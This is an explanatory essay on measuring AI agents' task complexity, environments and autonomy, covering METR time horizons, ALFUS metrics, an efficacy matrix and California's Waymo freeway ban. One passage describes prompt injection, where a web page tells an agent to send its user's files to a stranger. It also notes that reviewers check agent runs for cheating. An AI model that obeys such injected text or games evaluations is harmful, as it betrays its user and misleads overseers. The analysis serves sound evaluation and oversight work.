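The measure researchers now use most for agents is the 50% time horizon, the time skilled humans take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not require counting steps. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks and an agent's success at them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally,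 METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for this curve. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $p(t)$ is the agent's probability of success, then

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The number $\alpha$ is higher for more capable agents, and $\beta$ determines how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

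For example, an agent with a time horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7 has a predicted success rate of 67% on one-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is two hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but only about half an hour if 80% is required.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The migration agent in the earlier example ran for ten hours, but this doesn't show how long its task was, because a person might have needed several weeks, or one afternoon if the computer spent most of the ten hours copying data.

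*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's current figures. The time horizon on METR's largely software-related tasks was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

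METR needed harder tasks because the best models could already do nearly all of the old ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were that long, and for most of those METR had to guess how long a human would take instead of measuring it. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the old tasks.

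The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

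### How well human time measures complexity

Human time has two advantages over the ALFUS metrics. Anyone can understand it, and it predicts fairly well which tasks agents will fail. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks and found that tasks that take people longer were generally harder for the models.

The relationship between human time and difficulty for the models is weaker for short tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty hardly rose. An improvement from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and would count as equal if human time were a uniform scale of complexity.

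Tasks of similar length also differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure is mostly an average over tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, and the time a task takes people does not indicate which kind it is.

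Long tasks can also be simple. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems takes a person a thousand hours, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It requires each task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, which excludes work like the washing machine's. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another problem. Before timing anyone, METR therefore relies on a judgement about the structure of the task, much as ALFUS does.

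The result also depends on who does the timing runs. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. A developer who wrote the shop's invoicing code might correct the date in ten minutes, while a contractor might need two hours to find it. Most of the difference is the time the contractor spends learning code that the developer learned years earlier.

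METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the average. If three of four people give up on a task and the fourth finishes in an hour, its length is one hour, the same as a task that everyone completes in an hour. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, 29% of the tasks had no valid measurement, and METR used an expert's value instead.

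These problems are mostly about how to measure the time, and METR could reduce them by paying more people to attempt more tasks. Tasks that are difficult because they require good judgement raise a different problem. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person may need only a few minutes to score an argument, but that measurement leaves out the years of reading they rely on. Human time is therefore a better measure of complexity for software tasks with checkable results than for tasks that depend on judgement.

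### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies that use agents for their own work can check whether the pattern holds outside a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at research tasks that its staff gave them. In October 2026, the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

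A success rate of 46% suggests a horizon of around three hours, far below METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's results greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

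Part of this gap probably comes from the different ways of counting hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task rated at three hours could take one of METR's contractors a day. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Researchers choose what to delegate, so they may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The 46% is a good measure of how often delegation worked at OpenAI, but it isn't a second measurement of METR's time horizon.

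The figures of 79% and 25% show that agents' success is uneven, but not that it is uneven among tasks of equal length. If both figures covered tasks of two to four hours, the kind of task would matter more than its length. With a $\beta$ of 0.7, as in the earlier example, doubling the length of a task lowers a success rate of 79% only to about 65%, so length could explain little of the difference. But if the figures cover tasks of all lengths, the coding tasks may be longer. They would have to take people about eleven times as long to account for the whole gap, which is possible if checking a training run takes twenty minutes and writing the code takes most of a day. The percentages don't include task lengths, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, describes the failures as being on "complex" coding tasks, which fits either explanation.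 METR's example of the GPT-5 agent is better evidence that success varies among tasks of equal length.

The 46% figure also applies only to unaided work. In its September 2026 report in the same series, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The newsletter The Rundown AI noted that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours in that report had needed human intervention, and that the success charts excluded uncertain outcomes. An agent can therefore complete multi-day tasks with help and still fail more than half of the three-hour tasks it attempts alone.

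### Whether complexity depends on who does the task

The ALFUS group could not agree whether a mission's complexity changes with who performs it. Some participants argued that people and machines handle tasks differently and would therefore divide the same mission into different parts. Since the metrics start from that division, the score would change too. Others replied that a mission has the same requirements whoever carries it out, so its complexity should stay the same. Huang and colleagues record both arguments and leave the question for further analysis.

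The invoice job gives some support to both sides. A person would search for the date calculation, but an agent that can read the whole program at once could skip that step, so its version of the job would have fewer parts. In both cases, though, the invoices must show the right date and the other pages must keep working.

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model provides some evidence on whether a task's complexity depends on who performs it. It assigns each task a single difficulty for all 26 AI models and estimates how that difficulty relates to the time humans take. Human time would predict difficulty for AI closely if complexity were the same for every performer, and only weakly if it depended entirely on the performer. The results fall between these extremes, since human time is a good guide overall but a poor one for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. A single difficulty per task also does not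 fully explain which tasks each AI model fails, so Nguyen and Fithian allow for additional variation between particular models and tasks.

The group's notes consider a possible solution, a fourth axis for the "performer". It would cover, for example, how many missions a system can handle and how easily it switches between them. For language-model agents, most of this is capability, which existing benchmarks already measure. Task complexity can then describe only what the work requires, whoever does it, and the agent's strengths and weaknesses can be recorded separately.

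On this view, a forty-hour translation of a program into another language is complex because it has many parts that depend on each other. It remains complex even if an agent completes it but misjudges a ten-minute philosophical argument. That agent is good at translation, perhaps because it can test each part as it goes, and bad at the kind of judgement the argument needs. If complexity instead meant difficulty for the agent, the complexity of the same job would change with every new model, and nobody could use the score to compare two agents.

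A score that applies to every performer is less useful for predicting what one agent will do. To predict that, a user needs the agent's success rate on the particular kind of task. A rule that let METR's GPT-5 agent work alone on anything a person could finish in three hours would include many tasks the agent failed in every run. It would also exclude any longer tasks the agent could do reliably.

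## Difficulty of the environment and the consequences of acting in it

The invoice fault would be harder to repair if other developers were changing the same code that afternoon. If the shop instead had no test copy of its website, the same repair would be no harder, but a mistake would reach customers at once. ALFUS's environmental axis mainly measures how difficult the surroundings are, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy dimension measures how much an agent can affect them.

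### The solution ratio

The ALFUS group worked on two ways to measure environmental complexity: a general formula meant for any system, and a long list of physical conditions. The formula compares the number of choices a robot has with the number that would serve its mission, which Huang and colleagues call solutions:

$$\text{environmental complexity} = \frac{\text{possible choices}}{\text{correct choices}}$$

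A robot surrounded by miles of flat, empty field can move in any direction without harming its mission. Every choice is correct, so the complexity is 1. If none of the robot's choices works, the complexity is infinite. A disabled robot has no choices, which gives 0/0, which the group treats as undefined.

The formula also works on a web page. Suppose an agent has to download a receipt from a page with twenty things to click, two of which lead to the receipt. The complexity is 20/2, or 10, and an agent that clicked at random would be right one time in ten. The framework's summary table inverts this fraction into a "solution/possibility ratio". There the page scores 0.1 and a dead end scores 0, so a lower number means a more complex environment.

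The group planned to combine the ratios of all the spaces a robot passes through, but did not specify whether to add or multiply them. For ten such web pages in a row, each with a ratio of ten, adding gives 100 and multiplying gives ten billion. Either method can be reasonable. If a wrong click leaves the agent on the same page, a random clicker needs an average of ten clicks per page, or 100 in total. If any wrong click ends the attempt, a random clicker's chance of getting through all ten pages is one in ten billion. The difficulty of the site therefore depends on whether the agent can undo a mistake, which the ratio for a single page does not measure.

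The ratio also does not measure how hard a correct choice is to carry out. Huang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle crossing a bridge. The ratio may be 1 whether the bridge is wide or narrow, but a narrow bridge requires much more precise driving. A railway and a tunnel through rubble also both have a ratio of 1. The group therefore added a separate scale of difficulty for movement, which runs from open space, through three degrees of restriction, to a bridge narrower than the vehicle. A bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle would count as "highly restrictive". A web form with a single button can be just as restrictive if the site accepts dates and reference numbers only in an exact format.

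The ratio also does not reflect how easily the agent can recognise the correct choices. If the two correct links read "Download receipt" and the other eighteen are clearly about something else, the page is trivial for an agent that can read. If all twenty are unlabelled icons, the page may be very hard, but the ratio is 10 in both cases. ALFUS has a separate metric for this, based on how many features of the environment a system recognises and how accurately.

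Counting the choices can also be a problem. If the page has a search box as well, the agent can type an enormous number of phrases, most of them useless. This raises the ratio steeply, even though the search box probably makes the receipt easier to find. The ratio also depends on the task as well as the page, because a different errand would make different clicks correct.

Much of this was unfinished in 2007. The volume lists the scale for the solution ratio as "to be defined", and the group still had to write guidelines on how large an area counts as one space. It suggested a scale of none, slow, medium and fast for how fast an environment changes, but the specifics were also "to be defined".

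### A catalogue of physical conditions

The group's other approach was to list everything in the surroundings that could affect a vehicle. The list has nine categories: static features such as terrain and water depth, moving obstacles, electromagnetic interference, limits on mobility, maps and navigation aids, urban features, rural features, weather, and operational factors such as enemy fire and decoys.

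Some factors had draft scales. For example, the frequency of obstacles ran from less than one every five minutes to as many as ten a second, and their density from fewer than ten to 1,000 per square kilometre. Soil had only a list of types, such as sand, clay and gravel. Huang and colleagues point out that the type of soil doesn't determine how hard it is to cross, because clay may be easy to drive on until heavy rain makes it almost impassable for a light vehicle. They had no formulas for combinations of factors such as soil and rain.

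They also suspected that the catalogue depended too much on the particular system. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, while the small one can use a bridge too narrow for the large one, so the difficulty of each obstacle depends on the vehicle. The solution ratio was supposed to avoid this problem, but the vehicle's size also affects which of its choices are correct.

### What takes the place of terrain

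Few of the catalogue's entries apply directly to a software agent, which does not travel over ground and is seldom affected by weather, but many have counterparts in software.

| Feature | For an unmanned vehicle | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change | An explosion makes a road impassable | Seats sell out while the agent compares flights |
| Hidden state | Dust hides the road | A form looks empty, but the server has already saved an order |
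| Missing information | No map or satellite positioning | The documentation omits a rule that the program enforces |
| Hostile content | Enemy decoys | A web page contains text telling the agent to send its user's files to a stranger |
| Other agents | Traffic and wildlife | Two agents edit the same spreadsheet |
| Tools and permissions | A bridge is narrower than the vehicle | The agent can read a folder but can't write to it |

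The comparison with unmanned vehicles is weakest for hostile content. A decoy misleads a vehicle about what is in front of it, but hostile text can also change what an agent is trying to do, because a language model receives web pages and its user's instructions as the same kind of input. These attacks, known as prompt injection, also make average success rates less informative. An agent might handle 99 of 100 ordinary pages correctly but fail every time on a page where an attacker has found wording that works.

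An agent's tools and permissions affect how difficult an environment is, just as a vehicle's width does. An agent that can read only text cannot use a chart that exists only as an image, but an agent that can process images can. An evaluator comparing environments therefore has to state which tools and passwords the agent has.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of the paper in which Kwa and colleagues introduced time horizons, defines several of these features. An environment is dynamic if it changes in ways that matter to success even when the agent does nothing. It has "difficult counterfactuals" if the agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect. For example, an agent trying to speed up a computer network might wrongly blame its latest change for a slowdown that has an unrelated cause. Other definitions cover opponents that exploit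 the agent's weaknesses, coordination in real time, and information the agent has to seek out. Because each is a yes-or-no question, two people can apply the definitions without first agreeing on a scale, though the answers don't measure how fast a page changes.

Researchers more often sort environments by kind than by difficulty. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2025 survey that groups agent evaluations into code, web, operating-system, mobile, scientific and game environments. These groups are not ordered by difficulty, since a plain web page can be easier to use than a phone app, and a badly built web page can be much harder.

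The same compendium includes success weighted by path length, a measure of how efficiently an agent reaches a goal. A successful attempt scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the agent took, a failed attempt scores 0, and the final figure is the average over all attempts. Researchers designed the measure for agents that move through buildings and other spaces, but an evaluator could count clicks instead of metres. An agent that reaches the receipt in twelve clicks when the shortest path takes four scores one third for that attempt. The score depends on both the agent's skill and the site's layout, so it can rank sites by difficulty only if the same agent tries all of them on comparable errands.

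### Difficulty is not consequence

Winning a strategy game against an expert is very difficult, but losing usually does no harm. Deleting a company's customer records may take one short command, and the loss may be permanent. The solution ratio does not measure these consequences. On the page with the receipt, the ratio would be 10 whether all eighteen wrong clicks opened harmless help pages or one of them closed the user's account.

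ALFUS partly merges the difficulty of the environment with the consequences of acting in it. Its summary table describes environments at level 1 as static and simple, with low risks, and those at level 7 as highly dynamic, complex and adversarial, with high risks. Risk is also among the metrics for mission complexity, and Huang and colleagues suggest that safety could be a subset of either mission or environmental complexity. An evaluator would struggle to place a static, simple environment in which one mistake is disastrous, such as that of the customer records, because it fits level 1 for its simplicity and level 7 for its risks.

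If the difficulty is high, the owner of the records needs a more capable agent or a simpler interface. If the potential damage is high, the owner needs backups, spending limits or a person who approves deletions, even if the agent almost never makes a mistake. The owner could not tell from a middling score which of these measures to take.

### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the potential consequences with a matrix. They compare a financial AI that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, and a medical AI that suggests diagnoses with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The two systems in each pair might be equally good at finance or medicine, but they differ greatly in what they can change.

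One side of the matrix is the agent's causal impact within its environment. An agent with "observation only" can't change its environment. An agent with "constrained" impact can make only minor changes. It has few actions or only weak ones, and its effects tend to be local and temporary. Intermediate impact means substantial and lasting changes, and comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment.

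The other side is the type of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and often allows a reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, it acts on tangible objects without a human intermediary, and nobody can simply reset the results. Together they give six levels of efficacy, from E.0 to E.5:

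| Environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The matrix adds a score for impact to a score for environment, except for agents that only observe. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count for one, two and three. A mediated environment adds one, and a physical environment adds two. One step in impact therefore counts the same as one step in environment. A program with complete control of a simulated city gets E.3, as does a robot vacuum cleaner with a minor effect on a real living room. The matrix doesn't establish that the steps are equal, though treating them as equal may be reasonable as a rough guide to how much oversight each agent needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels as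 heuristics, and accept that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

They also suggest quantifying impact with a measure called empowerment, which runs from 0 to 1 and captures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent itself later perceives. They put the boundary between constrained and intermediate impact at 0.33 and the next boundary at 0.67. The measure suits a robot that sees the results of its movements. But a software agent might send a thousand emails and never see a reply, so its empowerment could be low even if the emails seriously affected the people who received them.

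Suppose an agent can write directly to a bank's payment system. None of the three environment types fits this case well. The environment is not simulated, because the payments are real, and it is not mediated, because no person has to interpret or approve a payment before the money moves. It is not clearly physical either, because an account balance is not a tangible object. If the agent has intermediate impact, its grade is E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on which type the evaluator picks. One of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own examples, a financial AI that executes transactions, has the same problem.

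"Physical" is probably the closest type, because a payment can be irreversible and happens without a human intermediary. This also fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criteria for distinguishing environments, which are how long changes persist, whether they are reversible and how they affect others. None of these criteria requires the environment to be tangible. Applying them directly would work better than choosing a type. For a company's production database, an evaluator would ask whether a person checks each change before it takes effect, how recent the backups are, and who relies on the data. If backups are hourly, deleting a table may lose an hour's work. If the agent also emails customers, those messages can't be undone by restoring a backup, so the same agent needs different grades for different actions.

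The matrix comes from the April 2025 version. The abstract of the August 2026 *Nature* article, which The Living Library reprints, lists the same four dimensions and still proposes grades for each. It does not mention a new type of environment for software that acts directly on the world.

### Evidence that surroundings affect agents

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents did worse on tasks with untidy details like those of real work, and tested whether this was a general pattern. They listed 16 "messiness" factors. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors were present in each task of two test collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and scored the task from 0 to 16 by counting them. Kwa and colleagues then compared the agents' success rate on each task with the rate expected from its length.

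On the HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. A task with six factors would therefore have a success rate about 24 points lower than a task with three, if both take people an hour. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not.

These tasks were still fairly tidy. Their average score was 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The drop of 8 points per factor can't continue that far, because an agent that completes half of the average tasks would have a success rate about 70 points lower on tasks with twelve factors, which is below zero.

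The result is also limited as evidence about environments. Only about half of the factors describe the agent's surroundings, such as whether they change or whether an opponent exploits mistakes. The others include how evaluators score the work, whether the task comes from real life and whether the agent has to modify itself. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, so the analysis probably overstates how much messiness in general matters. Messier tasks also tended to be longer.

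However, messiness did not slow the agents' progress. On tasks that take people less than an hour, their success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier half of the tasks.

A smaller experiment came closer to changing only the environment. In the original task, the agent had to find a fact in a collection of research papers stored in nested folders. Kwa and colleagues replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%.

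The likely reason is that the researchers also changed the instructions. The original instructions told the agent to look in "the AR report", but the file name used "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact words in the instructions, found nothing, and guessed. The new instructions mentioned only the folder, so the model searched more widely. There were about a hundred runs, and if each version had half of them, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The experiment shows that an environment can become much harder for people without becoming harder for an agent, but it doesn't show that disorder helps agents. The ALFUS group had left open whether environmental complexity differs between human and machine operators, and this is a small piece of evidence that it can.

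A task's difficulty can depend more on familiarity with the surroundings than on the work itself. One task from METR's own software was to write simple comments in ten files. The software's maintainers needed less than five minutes, a contractor took about an hour and a half, and AI models failed in all 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues found that the models usually knew the programming tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real project. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents would probably do much better.

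METR's newer work focuses on one part of messiness. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America describes the main question as how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to other work. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, is easiest to apply when software can check those results. An agent may do worse on work without such checks both because it has had less training of that kind and because it can't test its answer as it goes. Neither explanation concerns changing pages or hostile text, so the update's comparison of checkable and open-ended work can't replace a new messiness analysis.

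### Why benchmarks can't isolate the environment

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that the model scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

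These figures show rapid progress on work that nobody designed as a test, but they don't show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from the environment. The freelance projects have messier surroundings than the tasks behind METR's 27-hour time horizon, but they also require different skills and are judged by different standards. For example, a program may pass an automatic test and still not satisfy a paying client. Any of these differences could lower the score.

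The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% doesn't isolate the effect of the environment either, because better agents account for it if the projects stayed the same, as the comparison assumes. Similarly, the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same index reflects a difference between the models.

To measure the effect of an environment, researchers need to give the same agent the same task in different surroundings. For instance, an agent could book a simple trip and a complicated one, each on a travel site that stays fixed and on a copy whose pages keep changing. Suppose the changes lower its success rate from 90% to 80% on the simple trip and from 60% to 30% on the complicated one. A single difficulty score for the site would not show that the drop is larger for the complicated trip, so the researchers would have to report the result for each combination of task and site. Kwa and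 colleagues' experiment with the file names came close to this design, but would have been clearer if the instructions had stayed the same.

### A permission that depended on the environment

A regulator can treat environments differently without measuring how they differ. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In another incident, on Highway 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones that had continued despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had caused no injuries or collisions.

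The department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) adds that the restriction also covers the company's permit for driverless testing. The cars could still carry passengers on other roads with nobody at the wheel, so their task and permitted independence there had not changed.

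Waymo had already treated freeways as a separate environment. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). After California's ban, it paused freeway rides in the other states too, although the ban did not apply there.

The difficulty of freeway driving and the consequences of mistakes both contributed to the ban. A freeway is simpler than a city street in some respects because it has no pedestrians or traffic lights, but a construction closure can change its layout overnight. The department's "imminent hazard" finding was about what might happen if the cars kept making this mistake. At freeway speeds, an error near road workers could easily be fatal, so the lack of injuries so far was not a strong argument for leaving the permission in place.

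The restriction is also broader than the problem, because it keeps the cars off every freeway, including those with no construction. A ban on entering closures alone would have depended on the cars recognising closures, which they had just failed to do. Freeways are already on the map, so Waymo can keep its cars off them without that ability. Similarly, a company worried about the migration agent could revoke its password for the production database and let it work on a test copy, without relying on the agent to tell them apart.

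## Whether autonomy is separate from capability

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is separate from capability, which is how well an agent performs tasks. California's freeway ban of November 2026 reduced what Waymo's driverless cars were allowed to do without making them worse at driving. The developer of a language-model agent can make a similar change by deciding when the agent has to involve its user. The ALFUS group came close to the opposite view, treating a system as more independent the more it could do.

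### The argument that autonomy is a design decision

The argument runs as follows:

- With the model, the tools and the environment fixed, a developer can still choose how much to involve the user.
- An agent's autonomy is therefore a design decision, and not an inevitable result of its capability.
- Evaluators should therefore measure autonomy and capability separately.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the developer's choice with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At level 2, where the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user leaves the reading and summarising to the agent but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who lets it skip the article. At level 4, where the user is an approver, the agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It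 chooses and analyses the datasets itself. It asks for passwords at login screens and ignores any articles it still can't open.

These are only sketches of how an agent might behave, so they don't show that the two versions would produce equally good reports. But the argument only requires that the developer has a choice, and the developer does, because a program that blocks every action until the user approves it will make any agent wait, however capable it is.

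Turning the level 2 agent into the level 4 agent may also change its capability. The developer would probably have to change the interface and the prompts (the written instructions the model receives). The example keeps only the model, tools and environment constant, and Feng and colleagues elsewhere list prompts among the specifications that define an agent's capabilities. A prompt that makes the agent ask fewer questions could also make it a worse researcher. The developer's choice is therefore most clearly separate from capability when it concerns controls outside the model, such as an approval button.

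The conclusion that autonomy is a design decision is partly true by definition, because Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". Their more substantial claim is that equally capable agents can be useful at different levels of autonomy. A person learning a language may want help with an exercise but would learn little from an agent that translated everything. In expert work with high stakes, an unsupervised mistake may do serious harm, and it may be unclear who is accountable. Conversely, an agent with modest abilities can work alone if its task is simple and well defined.

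There is reason to measure autonomy and capability separately even if capability limits which level of autonomy a developer can choose. An engine limits a car's top speed, but nobody can tell how fast a car is going from the size of its engine. According to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks. If nobody can answer questions during such a test, the level 2 research agent may stop at its first question and fail, even though it uses the same model as the level 4 agent.

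### Agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Other authors often use the two words interchangeably. Feng and colleagues accept that software may not have true intentions, and use "intention" broadly for whatever drives the agent to act.

Feng and colleagues' counterpart to the washing machine is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Huang and colleagues rejected the washing machine's high grade, but Feng and colleagues accept a high autonomy grade for the calculator agent and describe what it lacks as low agency. Either way, an evaluator needs to know more than how independent the system is.

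Agency also differs from capability, since the calculator agent could run on the strongest model available and still only do sums. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* treats agency as "operational reach" and divides it into five cumulative levels, so an agent at a higher level can typically do everything an agent at a lower level can.

The distinction gives a company two ways to make its migration agent safer. It can remove the agent's command for deleting tables, which reduces agency, or require approval for each deletion, which reduces autonomy. Removing the command protects the records even from a careless approver, but then someone else has to delete the old tables.

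Changing an agent's tools can also change how often it involves people. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent given a new tool for manipulating a database may seek approval in more situations. The calculator agent has few reasons to consult people.

### What greater capability makes possible

In *Position*, the conference version of *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) write that "Increasing capabilities unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them." An interaction paradigm is a way of dividing work between a person and an AI, such as using it as a tool or as a collaborator. Greater capability unlocks a paradigm by making it possible for people to deploy and adopt it successfully. Designers and users choose among the unlocked paradigms, partly on the basis of safety, and the level of autonomy they choose "need not be the maximum achievable".

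Morris and colleagues predict how much capability each level of autonomy requires, but they did not test these predictions. Using AI as a consultant is possible with a narrow system that matches the median skilled adult at its task, and likely with one at the 90th percentile. It is also likely with a general system that is only somewhat better than an unskilled person at most tasks, because such a system may be much better at a few of them. Full autonomy becomes likely only with general systems at the 99th percentile or above.

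They also give reasons to use less autonomy than the technology allows. Even when cars that can drive themselves anywhere are common, people may still want to drive, for instance to learn, to take a driving test or for pleasure. People may also have to drive when extreme weather makes the sensors unreliable, though in that case, unlike the others, the car can't safely drive itself.

Feng and colleagues complain that earlier frameworks, including this one, suggest that powerful capabilities produce effective agents only at higher levels of autonomy. This is mostly unfair to Morris and colleagues, who state that lower levels may remain desirable for particular tasks even as AI advances. The complaint has some basis in their table, which pairs each higher level with more capable AI and illustrates the lowest level of AI use with modest tools, such as a search engine and a grammar checker. A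 reader could easily conclude that a better model belongs at a higher level, although Morris and colleagues write in the caption that the best level need not be the highest achievable one. The complaint applies even less to the framework of Mitchell and colleagues, who argue against building agents at the top level.

### Capability in the ALFUS independence axis

Huang and colleagues consider a system more independent of humans the more it can do in each of seven functions, from sensing to acting. For example, it might sense a wider area or make complex plans instead of simple ones. They leave open how to measure these abilities.

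If autonomy is graded by a list of abilities, a better camera could make a robot more independent even if its operator continued to steer it exactly as before. The operator's share of the mission time and the level at which the operator gives commands would stay the same. Setting levels by who controls each function gives a different result. A robot that can plan a route but follows one its operator drew is independent by the list of abilities, but much less so by the work it performs.

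ALFUS also defines a "mode of operation", which is how an operator runs a system and can be remote control, teleoperation, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. Huang and colleagues state that modes are distinct from autonomy levels, but later suggest using the modes as a basis for the levels. If they had kept the two separate, the mode could have expressed something like Feng and colleagues' design decision, since an operator can switch a robot to remote control without making it worse at navigating.

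The possible fourth axis for the performer, also called the "hidden" axis, would have covered such abilities separately. A faster processor, a sharper camera or a longer arm may let a robot handle harder missions and environments, but none of the three axes measures the equipment directly. The group could leave these differences implicit in the mission and environment scores or make them explicit on the new axis. It did not develop the idea beyond noting that it might require a whole new set of metrics.

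For language-model agents, it is better to score capability separately from independence. Suppose a company gives its migration agent a stronger model but still requires approval for every deletion. With separate scores, only the capability score rises. If capability counts towards independence, the independence score rises too, and someone who sees only that score may think that people now approve fewer deletions.

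### How capability limits the developer's choice

A developer can set any agent to work alone, but a weak agent will often fail. Suppose a job has twenty steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Working alone, the agent completes about 36% of its jobs. If a person catches and corrects four out of five mistakes, it completes about 82%. A developer who needs an 80% success rate therefore can't leave the person out.

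Some forms of human involvement also require capability. Feng and colleagues' level 3 and level 4 agents have to judge when to contact the user, which not every agent can do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files, graded them on Mirsky's six-level scale. At level 2 of that scale, an agent carries out well-defined subtasks on its own. At level 3, it also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person. The agents in the study appeared to be at level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

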